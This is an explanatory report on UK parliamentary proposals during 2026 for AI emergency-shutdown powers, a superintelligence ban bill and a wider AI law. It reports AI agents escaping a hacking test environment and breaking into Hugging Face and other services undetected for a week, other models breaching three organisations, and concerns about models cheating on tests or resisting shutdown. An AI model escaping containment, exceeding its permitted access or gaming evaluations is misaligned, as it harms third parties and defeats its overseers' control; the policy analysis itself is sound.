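The second and third rows conflict with what Sobel told MPs in a Westminster Hall debate on 2 June. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he said the power would also apply where there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". He named AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centres as threats it would cover.

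The wording covers the first threat fairly well but hardly covers the second. A company developing superintelligence would train and test it before offering it to anyone, and the definition, read literally, would exclude an unreleased model even if it escaped and attacked a hospital. This case is plausible, since OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment. A sympathetic court might read the words more broadly, and ministers could have fixed the problem with a short amendment.

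### A debate in the Commons without a vote

MPs debated the clause on 16 June, at the bill's report stage, in a group with nearly 20 other new clauses. Sobel explained what data centres are and said that having them in the UK allows the government to regulate them. He noted that Greater London is Europe's largest market for them.

Several other MPs talked that day about hidden kill switches in imported equipment. The chair of Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy said Norway and Denmark had found them in hundreds of buses from China. The same worry applies to Sobel's proposal, because a system for shutting down every large data centre in the country would be a valuable target for a hostile state. The clause provides for secure channels but leaves the details to the regulations.

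MPs voted on three proposals, according to Valerie Vaz MP, but not on Sobel's new clause 12. The government won all three votes. The closest, on a Conservative amendment about sharing information with foreign states, had a majority of 84. Sobel's clause would almost certainly have lost too, and a vote would have forced its Labour sponsors to choose between it and their party. MPs then passed the bill without a vote, and it went to the Lords the next day, 17 June, without the clause.

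Another unsuccessful proposal in the same group would have required the national cyber incident team to send AISI technical information within 72 hours when an incident materially involved autonomous systems based on machine learning. This was closer to what the government did in October, when it introduced its own amendment on learning from AI cyber incidents.

### Why the government said no

That peer, Lord Clement-Jones, revived the idea in early September with his own amendment. He argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown" and called for a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The purpose was to stop a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure.

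The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal on Friday 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for developing their products safely, AISI would continue its work and the cyber bill would improve data centre security. Officials said they were exploring whether the most significant risks needed further "targeted interventions".

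Earlier that week, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. At Prime Minister's Questions on the Wednesday, Andy Burnham mentioned that he had given Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table.

The government is right that the power would not reach models abroad. But neither Sobel nor Clement-Jones claimed that it would turn AI off everywhere, and neither wanted to routinely block access to foreign models. They wanted a way to stop a dangerous system running in Britain. The same system might also be running abroad, which is a reason to do more, but it doesn't explain why ministers should be unable to stop the British copy. The spokesperson's other points concern prevention, which does not help much once it has failed. It would have been a better argument to say that the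 government could already deal with such an emergency under other laws.

### Other amendments in the Lords

Peers proposed several related changes that autumn. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes two of them:

- Lord Tarassenko, who had called in January for legal powers to test models, put forward three amendments on statutory powers for AISI and cited the attack on Hugging Face.
- Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend bringing new industries under the rules. He thought the bill too narrow because it covers only 12 sectors. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator.

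Baroness Kidron's amendment was narrower but would have affected any shutdown power. The bill covers data centres above a certain size, measured by the electrical load of their computers. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that she wanted to let Ofcom include a smaller one if an incident there could significantly harm the economy or daily life. Without that change, someone could run a dangerous model in a data centre too small for the bill to cover.

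Ministers were seeking more powers of their own at the same time. They proposed 64 amendments to the bill, which the culture department had taken over because Burnham had abolished the department that wrote it. UK Parliament's list for 26 August includes new powers to give directions about vendors where there is a risk to national security. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, said these could force companies to get Cabinet Office clearance before signing some technology contracts. So the government was willing to intervene in private companies' decisions on security grounds, but not to take the power that Sobel and Clement-Jones proposed.

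On 12 October the government went a little further on AI. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that ministers would explore strengthening the bill, and that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. Ministers also wanted to find a way for organisations to report near misses. A week later the government put forward the amendment on AI incidents. Smith expected a debate on 26 October, at the last stage at which peers normally make substantial changes. Even on her broad reading, ministers could punish companies that refuse inspections or tests but couldn't switch off a model.

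The bill was still not law on 30 November, when Burnham promised to pass it. Because the government had amended it in the Lords, MPs must approve those changes before it can become law. They can normally discuss only the changes at that stage, so Sobel has little chance of bringing his clause back.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The most serious objection is that shutting down a data centre could also cut off everyone else who uses it. A large site may host hospital records, payroll systems and online shops alongside an AI model. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, told the June debate that Amazon and Microsoft have an estimated 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, in which customers rent computing power over the internet. She had asked for years how much the government depends on the two companies, and said nobody in government keeps track.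 A minister who ordered a site to shut might therefore not know which public services would stop, and the order could cause the large-scale disruption to essential services that the clause is meant to prevent.

Sobel answers that the power is a last resort. The clause also lets the minister shut down the AI system alone, which would usually be enough. However, it doesn't require the minister to try that first, to consider the effect on other customers or to warn them. Only the "operator or provider" can seek compensation, so a hospital that lost access to its records for a week couldn't. Regulations could fix these problems fairly easily.

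Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* describes the bill's ordinary duties, which require operators to keep services running through measures such as redundancy, meaning spare capacity that takes over when something breaks. Redundancy would protect some of the hospitals and businesses that rely on a data centre when it is shut down. It could also make the shutdown less effective, because a company that runs its model at several sites may have software that automatically moves the work elsewhere. The minister would have to order the company's other British sites to stop the model too, and would have no power over its foreign sites.

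A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* accepts that the political motive is clear but doubts that such a switch would be simple to operate. One practical difficulty is that the definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which would include a spam filter. Nearly every data centre runs such a system, so nearly all of those the bill covers could have to install equipment and hold exercises because of a danger that only a few present. A threshold based on computing power would be cheaper, but it would miss a small model put in charge of something important.

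A company could also avoid the power by serving British customers from abroad. Britain would lose the data centre's jobs, and the minister could not shut the model down. Smith warns more generally that regulation slows Britain's access to new models, citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that 7% of releases reached the UK later than the US or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU. But the UK had no frontier AI law that could have caused those delays, and a power that ministers might never use would probably affect companies' decisions less than rules they had to follow every day.

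ITPro reports that industry critics of Clement-Jones's amendment said a kill switch solved only half the problem, and that British firms also had to rely less on foreign technology. Onwurah had given an example in June, when she pointed out that the US government had withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. It could already cut British users off from an American model, but British ministers had no clear power over a model running in the UK. Sobel called the proposed power an "essential first step", which is a fair description if further steps follow.

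The last objection is that ministers already have emergency powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary emergency laws when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by cutting off energy or communications. Such laws would probably allow it to close a data centre. Sobel was exaggerating a little when he told MPs that kill switch powers don't exist. Clement-Jones more carefully said that ministers lack a "clear" power of this kind.

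The 2004 Act is slow and politically difficult to use, and no government used its emergency powers even during the pandemic. An AI agent could do serious damage while lawyers drafted the regulations. The strongest argument for Sobel's clause is that the Act can't help if operators have never practised a shutdown. But the Act gives Parliament more control than Sobel's clause, which includes neither a vote nor a time limit. Emergency regulations under the Act lapse seven days after ministers bring them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

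### How the clause differs from the promised frontier bill

Sobel's clause is mostly about data centre owners, while Labour's manifesto promised rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. No text of the promised bill exists, so the comparison below uses Peter Kyle's plans from before the election.

| | Promised frontier bill, as Kyle described it | New clause 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | A few AI developers | Data centre operators |
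| Which AI it covers | The most powerful models | Almost any AI |
| When it applies | During development and testing | Mainly after AI has helped compromise a network |
| What officials learn | Test results and plans for large training runs | What caused an emergency or might cause one |

Kyle's plan would have told officials which models were dangerous but given them no power to stop one in an emergency. Sobel's clause would have given them that power, but not the information they needed to use it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to order a shutdown, and AISI can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In practice, the minister would often be relying on the company whose model had gone wrong to admit it. Tarassenko's amendments on AISI's powers would have done more to address this problem than Clement-Jones's kill switch.

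A frontier law could also influence companies abroad, because Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, wherever the model runs. It would influence them before release, when a developer that wants British customers has a reason to cooperate.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel introduced a private member's bill in September to ban superintelligence. In the bill, he didn't have to present the danger as a fault in a computer network.

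## The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and the letter asking Burnham to back it

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel asked the Commons for permission to introduce the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban superintelligence in the UK. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his request as a Ten Minute Rule motion. Under that rule a backbench MP gets ten minutes to argue for a new law, an opponent may speak for as long, and no minister has to reply. MPs gave Sobel permission, which only put the bill in the queue for a debate.

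ControlAI had written the bill and published it the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft it, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a British ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

Sobel told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", as Pinsent Masons reports. He warned of an entity that could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. The bill's definition includes none of these abilities.

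### A definition based on what a system could do

The full text is in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 42-section draft. Its definition of superintelligence is almost word for word the same as the one Pinsent Masons quotes from the bill Sobel introduced.

Under section 3 of the draft bill, an AI system is an artificial superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Section 2 treats a system as AI if it can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance.

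This definition depends on whether the British state could still stop a machine, whereas most definitions compare the machine with people. It avoids the need to measure intelligence and keeps narrow systems like AlphaFold legal. It is also closer to what campaigners fear, which is losing control.

But the definition would also cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. A hacking tool that could disable police and military communications for weeks might qualify even if it could do nothing else. Section 3 doesn't require the system to act autonomously, so one that obeyed a hostile government would count. By contrast, ControlAI described superintelligence in Sobel's earlier clause on emergency shutdowns as AI that can "autonomously" compromise national security.

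Criminals circumvent the police every day, so the circumvention part of the test is easy to meet. Whether the whole test is met therefore depends almost entirely on the words "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The draft doesn't define them, so a court would have to decide how much damage is serious.

### Controls on the steps before superintelligence

A ban that applied only once a system could defeat the army would come too late, so much of the draft deals with what it calls precursors. It has three kinds:

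- resources, meaning measurable inputs such as the computing power of specialised AI chips
- skills, meaning abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence
- accelerants, meaning research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely

The Home Secretary, the minister in charge throughout the draft, would have to list four skills in regulations: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, obtaining enough money to hire staff or buy infrastructure, and developing dangerous technology such as chemical or nuclear weapons. An AI system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use that skill without meaningful human direction.

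Companies that supply computing power would have to record who uses it and, as far as they know, for what. The Home Secretary would choose which suppliers this covers, starting with the largest, and publish their names. Suppliers of any size would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

Developers would have to take precautions against improving the four skills, such as filtering their training data and not rewarding a model for using those skills. Before setting these rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which dangers they address and why they go no further than necessary. The rules would then take effect without a vote unless MPs or peers objected.

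The draft treats automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train other AI systems, much more severely. Doing it would be a crime with the same maximum penalty as building a superintelligence. But the ban applies only where no person has specified or approved the AI's goals and methods before each "material stage" of the research, so a company could presumably legally let a model write all the code while a researcher approved each stage.

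This part would affect companies immediately. In November 2026 AISI told Andy Burnham that AI companies were "now using AI to build their next models", according to LBC. How much they would have to change depends on what a court counts as a material stage.

The most troublesome provision is in section 7, which makes it a crime to do anything designed to "facilitate" the development of superintelligence. Any work designed to materially improve one of the four skills counts as facilitating it, and good intentions are no defence. Read literally, this covers a British security firm that trains a model to break into its clients' systems so that they can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. It would also cover government hackers doing similar work, since the ban binds the Crown. ControlAI probably didn't mean to outlaw defensive research, though it could argue that a model that hacks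 by itself is dangerous whoever trained it.

### A model that beats people on every test

If a company in London trained a model that outscored people on every standard test of AI ability, from law exams to advanced mathematics, the model would be superintelligent in the usual sense of the word, even if it followed instructions and had never tried to get round its operators.

It would probably be illegal under the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the United States on 23 September. That bill covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, a test closer to Sobel's definition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders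 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Under Sobel's bill, a model's legality would depend on why it is under control, not on its benchmark scores. A model that couldn't beat the police or the army however hard it tried would be legal. One that could beat them but reliably obeys its operators would probably be illegal, because the definition is about capability and makes no exception for good behaviour. The wording is unclear about a model that could beat them only if it got out of a sealed building. A prosecutor would argue that such a model "can" cause serious damage, and the company would reply that it can't while it is confined.

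The company would probably break the law much earlier. A model that beats people on every benchmark also beats them on hacking benchmarks, so its training must have improved at least one of the four skills. If the staff intended that improvement, they committed the section 7 offence. If it was a side effect of general training, a court would presume that they had run a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the staff gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

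In judging whether the company was reckless, the court would give it credit for extra precautions against creating a superintelligence, but not for precautions meant to manage one after it exists. Spending on making a superintelligence obedient could count in the company's favour only at sentencing.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a controlled environment where OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI later found that they had also used login details exposed online to get into other services, as Mondaq recounts, and MeriTalk puts the number at four. The models were outside the test environment for a week before OpenAI realised, according to Fortune (2026), and by then someone had already reported the incident to the FBI.

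These agents would not have counted as a superintelligence under section 3. Their main victim was a private company, and no British authority lost the ability to do its job. Even if their capabilities matter more than their actions, as a lawyer could argue, they broke into a website, and nothing in OpenAI's disclosures suggests that they could have defeated the armed forces.

However, the models were clearly good at hacking, one of the four skills. OpenAI had set them a hacking test, but nobody directed the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had done this work in London with the bill in force, the Home Secretary could have sent in inspectors or ordered the company to stop, even without evidence of a crime. Prosecutors would have looked mainly at the training that made the models so good at hacking, because testing a skill doesn't improve it.

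OpenAI is an American company, though, and if it did all the work in the United States, it would have committed no offence under the bill. Even if it had done the work in London, officials could have acted only once they knew about the escape, and OpenAI didn't notice it for a week.

To get such information to officials faster, the draft would protect whistle-blowers and create a self-reporting scheme that reduces the fear of prosecution for accidents. That summer, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Mondaq attributes this to a misunderstanding with Anthropic's testing partner, which left the models with internet access, rather than to a deliberate escape. Companies would have less reason to look for such mistakes if their staff might face life in prison.

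ControlAI got the timing wrong in its draft bill. The offences would come into force three months after the bill became law, but ministers would have six months to set up the protections, so for up to three months a company could be prosecuted for an accident it had honestly reported.

### Who would decide, and when

No scientific body would certify that a system is or isn't a superintelligence. Ministers and juries would make the main decisions:

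| Question | Who decides? | On what evidence? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources, skills and research goals count as precursors? | The Home Secretary, starting with those named in the bill | Scientific advice | Before anyone builds a superintelligence |
| Must a developer stop work? | The Home Secretary | A reasonable belief, based on tests if there is time | Before or after |
| Has someone committed an offence? | A jury | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, with expert witnesses | After the work, but possibly before a superintelligence exists |

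The Home Secretary could hand enforcement to a public authority. AISI is the obvious candidate, and Sobel suggested it in December 2025, but the draft doesn't name it. Under Burnham's reorganisation AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, so the Home Secretary would depend on another department's scientists.

Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so testers would have to measure the four skills and infer the rest. The Home Secretary could set thresholds for a material improvement, but passing one would not be conclusive proof. According to Mondaq, AISI's research also suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models become more capable. That would make test results harder to trust.

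Proving intent would also be difficult, because although several companies openly say they want to build superintelligence, none says it wants a system that can overpower the police. They would tell the jury that they were designing something helpful and controllable, and might well believe it. The recklessness offence would therefore probably matter more than the intent offence. The test for recklessness is what a reasonable person with the same expertise would have done, and experts disagree widely about that. A defendant could call a witness who, like Yann LeCun, thinks fears of extinction are misplaced.

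### Penalties, inspections and orders to stop

An individual who helped build, deploy or operate a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, the same maximum as in the Online Safety Act 2023. The court could add a daily fine while the offence continued. It would also have to confiscate the models, data and hardware involved and normally have them destroyed. The American bill has a lower maximum sentence of 20 years, but would let courts dissolve an offending company.

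Anyone partly responsible for another person's offence would also count as having committed it, including employees such as an engineer who took part in the company's work. To escape conviction, the engineer would have to show that they didn't intend to take part in an offence, couldn't reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

Section 25 would give officials the access that AISI must now negotiate with developers. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to an AI system and run their own tests on it. They could also stop the company from watching or keeping the results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

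The Home Secretary could also issue two kinds of order to stop work. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken or is likely to break the rules, and that carrying on might contribute to a superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum length for it. An emergency direction requires only that a skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens national security, even if nobody has broken the rules. It lasts for up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it after giving Parliament reasons. The draft provides no right of appeal against either order, so a company would have to ask for judicial review.

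The draft also contains careless cross-references. Section 18 sets the penalty for an offence under section 14(1), but section 14 has no subsections, and section 20 refers to the wrong subsection of section 13. Parliament could easily correct these errors, but defence lawyers could exploit them if it didn't.

### Work abroad and the duty to seek a treaty

The offences would apply only if a substantial part of the work, including organisational work as well as computing, took place in the UK. A training run on American computers could therefore fall under the ban if staff in London were directing it. Google DeepMind would be the most exposed of the leading developers, and Google could reduce the risk by moving people elsewhere. A company that did all its work in California could carry on as before, and could probably sell the result to British customers as long as it ran the system abroad.

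A British ban would therefore do little by itself to stop anyone building superintelligence, so the bill's international duties matter a great deal. The Home Secretary would have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, with inspections to check compliance and measures to draw in countries that refuse to join. Ministers would have to hold an international meeting on the subject at least once every six months. They would also have to plan for a superintelligence appearing in Britain or abroad, rehearse the plan every six months and report to Parliament every year.

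The draft requires talks with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Home Secretary would decide whether to hold talks with other countries, including China, without which a worldwide ban would have little effect. The draft only requires the government to seek a treaty, so a reluctant minister could comply by holding two unproductive meetings a year. But the annual report would give MPs something specific to ask about.

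### The letter to Burnham

On 11 September, three days after Sobel introduced the bill, The Guardian reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had written to Burnham asking him to support it. ControlAI published the letter, in which the signatories also asked Burnham to use the UK's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to pursue an international agreement in 2027. They wanted "a coalition of the willing to tackle this national and international security threat" (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*).

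Stan says the signatories include Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party names, but gives no count for each party. Fifteen signatories were former ministers. Apart from Sobel, Stan names one MP, John McDonnell, and four peers: Lord Goldsmith, Lord Butler, Baroness Foster and the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat. At least McDonnell, Goldsmith, Butler and Foster had already signed ControlAI's campaign statement. Goldsmith was also a public face of the December 2025 campaign for regulation, along with Lord Browne, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

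The letter seems to have come largely from people who already supported ControlAI. It was valuable because it committed them to more than the campaign statement, which asks for binding regulation without any detail. The letter asked the prime minister to support a particular bill, with life sentences and a ban on automated AI research. Some signatories may not have read all 42 sections, but a minister could fairly ask them to defend what the bill contained.

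In July Sobel had written that superintelligence must be a national security priority and that AI safety must be part of the G20 presidency. The letter made the same two points. The first explains why superintelligence is defined by its power to defeat the army and the police, since that definition makes it a matter for the Home Secretary rather than a technology minister.

### Darren Jones's treaty for safe development

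Two days before The Guardian's report, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had written publicly that AI could kill all humans. Darren Jones, a Labour MP and former Cabinet Office minister, responded to this and other warnings with an open letter to Burnham, UN secretary-general António Guterres and Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. He wrote that "governments must now step in" whether people feared the end of humanity or suspected marketing hype, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

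Jones asked for "a new multi-national treaty for the regulated and safe development of superintelligence". The published extracts contain no separate request to the UN, such as for a new agency or a General Assembly vote, so Guterres apparently received the same general appeal as the other two. Including him made sense because China belongs to the UN but not to the OECD.

He added that he did not want a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour. Jones wanted governments to make the development of superintelligence safe, whereas the treaty in Sobel's bill would prohibit it, even in a laboratory under strict international supervision. Newspaper readers could easily have taken Jones's letter and the one ControlAI published as parts of the same campaign, since both came from parliamentarians worried about superintelligence and both asked for an international agreement.

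Jones's version would be easier for the United States or China to accept, because neither would have to give up the technology. It also assumes that safe development is possible, which Sobel and many of the researchers he relies on doubt. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make such a system reliably do what people want. If he is right, Jones's treaty would either allow dangerous work or amount to a moratorium until someone finds a way to do that.

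### The government's answer

The government had already rejected the bill when The Guardian reported the letter. On 8 September, before Sobel's motion, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a ban but were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. According to Stan's article, the government did not consider the bill the right approach.

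Neither article gives detailed reasons. In LBC's report on the researchers' warnings and Jones's letter, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". That is a fair point against a ban in one country, but it doesn't answer the bill's sponsors, who agree and therefore want to oblige ministers to seek a treaty.

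The text of the bill offers better grounds for refusing. Section 7 could criminalise useful security work, and the most likely effect on Google DeepMind is that some of its staff would move abroad, where AISI would have even less access to their models. Amendments could fix the first problem, but the second would remain until other countries passed similar laws. The best defence of the bill is that some country has to go first. Britain could also offer to suspend or repeal its ban if no treaty followed, though the draft doesn't include such an offer.

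Burnham moved closer to the letter's second request on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office announced that he had promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on it. He also warned that AI able to build itself without human control would be a dangerous tipping point. The bill would ban that step as automated AI research. But none of his four proposed guardrails is a prohibition. They would require AI to do what people want and developers to be open about the risks, which is closer to Jones's approach than to Sobel's.

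### The second reading listed for 13 November

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November 2026 but almost certainly didn't get one. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) previewed a debate that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was about to open. Lake supports ControlAI's campaign, so he is unlikely to have let a newspaper call his debate the first if MPs had just discussed Sobel's bill.

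This evidence is indirect, and the word "first" is loose, because Iqbal Mohamed had opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall almost a year earlier. But what usually happens to such bills supports the same conclusion. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule come behind the 20 ballot bills, and the rest are normally taken in the order in which their sponsors claimed that Friday. UK Parliament lists at least one other bill for second reading that day. It had its first reading in July, so its sponsor probably claimed the date before Sobel did.

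Each time the Commons doesn't reach the bill, Sobel can name another Friday, until the session ends and private members' bills lapse. The next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, so the bill could stay on the list for another year without a debate. There is no sign that it had got past its first reading by 4 December.

### A ban on a future system and duties on today's companies

Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful existing models, on the assumption that they would carry on under supervision. Sobel's bill would instead ban artificial superintelligence, which nobody has built. In December 2025 he wanted the ban included in the promised frontier AI bill, but nine months later he asked for it in a separate bill.

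That separation made it easier for ministers to refuse. A Labour MP can remind colleagues that they all stood for election on the promised frontier bill, but life sentences for AI researchers were in no one's election platform. Ministers can therefore reject Sobel's bill without breaking their word, and a bill based on Peter Kyle's plans would keep the promise without giving the letter's signatories what they asked for.

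The bill also covers the present. Its precautions would apply to anyone whose AI might improve one of the four skills, a wider group than the manifesto's "handful of companies". It leaves out much of what Kyle proposed. A company could still publish its safety report weeks late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers would have no general duty to tell the government about large training runs, although computing suppliers would report how much capacity their biggest customers used.

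The inspection powers would fit the promised frontier bill as well as they fit Sobel's bill. Ministers could copy section 25 into it, let AISI test models before release without asking permission, and leave the argument about a ban for later.

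## Cross-party calls for a wider AI law

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has tried since 2023 to pass a law addressing the AI that already sorts job applications or checks benefit claims. The promised frontier bill and Sobel's ban on superintelligence would do little about these systems. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked ministers for an even wider law.

### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

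Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023, soon after a King's Speech that included no government bill on AI. Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023) describes it as simply a framework for more detailed regulations, so ministers would have written most of the rules later. However, the first clause, which appears in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024*, required the secretary of state to make regulations creating the bill's main institution, the AI Authority.

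The Authority would have worked alongside existing regulators such as Ofcom. It would have coordinated them, looked for gaps in what they cover and monitored risks across the economy, according to *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (Holmes, 2026). The bill would also have written six principles into law: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, inclusion and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision). The Conservative government had already asked regulators to follow most of these voluntarily. Companies would have had duties on transparency, labelling, audits and the use of copyrighted work, and Holmes also wants businesses to appoint an officer responsible for AI.

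One of Holmes's examples is a young person whose job application is rejected by software before anyone has read it. Today the applicant may never find out that software made the decision. Under the bill, the employer would probably have to disclose that it used AI, a named officer would answer for the system, and the Authority would be expected to notice if no regulator was overseeing recruitment. Holmes collected other cases, involving scam victims, benefit claimants and transplant patients, in a 2025 report, *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*. In its foreword, he writes that AI often affects people without their knowledge.

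The bill got further than most. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023) dates its second reading to 22 March 2024 and its third to 10 May. In between, peers skipped the line-by-line committee stage, as they do when nobody wants to amend a bill. Ministers preferred to let existing regulators apply the principles without legal force for a while. But peers rarely vote down a private member's bill, since a government that dislikes one can let it run out of time in the Commons. The bill fell when Sunak called the election less than two weeks after the third reading.

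Labour sounded more supportive of a wider AI law when it was in opposition. At the bill's third reading, Lord Leong, speaking for the party, said there was "consensus about the need for some kind of AI regulation" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024)). By January 2026 he was a minister and doubted that one bill could cover everything.

Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025, a week after the government had, in the words of Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*, put AI regulation "very firmly on the back burner". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows no stage after that first reading. The session ended in spring 2026 without a debate on the bill's principle, and the bill lapsed a second time.

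### The minister's reply in June 2026

Holmes then asked, in a question for short debate, whether the UK needed a cross-sector AI bill. Seventeen peers spoke on 4 June, most for about two minutes (Hansard's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026)).

Most wanted some kind of legislation but disagreed about who should enforce it. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former lord chief justice, said that lawyers faced the same problems with AI as everyone else, including bias, confidentiality and copyright, and that one set of principles should govern them all, preferably under a single regulator. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, wanted a short law telling existing regulators to apply the principles. He opposed a single regulator and cited as a warning the Online Safety Act, which took about seven years to become law after it was first proposed. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, thought cross-sector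 rules were unsuited to warfare.

Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, opposed new regulation, arguing that large companies can afford compliance departments and small rivals can't. That is a fair objection to Holmes's bill, which would cover small firms too, but it applies much less to a law on a handful of frontier developers. Young also argued that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first, and cited Anthropic giving AISI its Mythos model to evaluate. That argument looked weaker after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

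Lord Clement-Jones asked why ministers did not use "their own manifesto" to bring forward a cross-sector framework. The manifesto's promise was much narrower and gave them no mandate for one. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer who has signed ControlAI's campaign statement, asked why the government had dropped the narrower commitment in favour of regulating AI at the point of use.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, defended regulation at the point of use because AI is a general-purpose technology. In January the government had written to 19 regulators asking each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. She also pointed to a forthcoming regulating for growth bill, which would let businesses test new products in sandboxes (controlled trials under relaxed rules). Much of her answer to Holmes, who had asked for new duties on AI, was about loosening existing ones. Clement-Jones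 feared that a successful trial could lead ministers to disapply a law permanently.

### The human rights committee's inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the same gaps in a formal inquiry. It has six MPs and six peers. Eleven of them attended at least one of two hearings in February 2026, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) and its *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026):

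| Party or group | Members at the February hearings |
|---|---|
| Labour (5) | Juliet Campbell, Baroness Chakrabarti, Lord Rook, Alex Sobel, Peter Swallow |
| Conservative (3) | Lord Murray of Blidworth, Lord Sewell of Sanderstead, Sir Desmond Swayne |
| Liberal Democrat (2) | Tom Gordon, Baroness Hamwee |
| Crossbench (1) | Lord Alton of Liverpool, then the chair |

By the time the committee reported, Sobel had succeeded Alton as chair.

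On 25 February, Chakrabarti, a human rights lawyer, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks in its design. Narayan could think of one example, the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decisions. In most other areas, he said, regulators check after release whether a system complies with the law. Chakrabarti suggested that the UK had no prior approval regime for AI like the one it has for medicines. Narayan answered that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that AISI could examine models before release. AISI can do so only when the developer agrees.

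Narayan made a better case for the existing approach when asked whether it had any gaps. He said the Online Safety Act did not cover some AI chatbots, so ministers were seeking powers in another bill to extend the Act to them. A government can fix a specific problem this way faster than it can pass a general law. But it has to notice the problem first, and Alton pointed out that people had already asked chatbots how to kill themselves.

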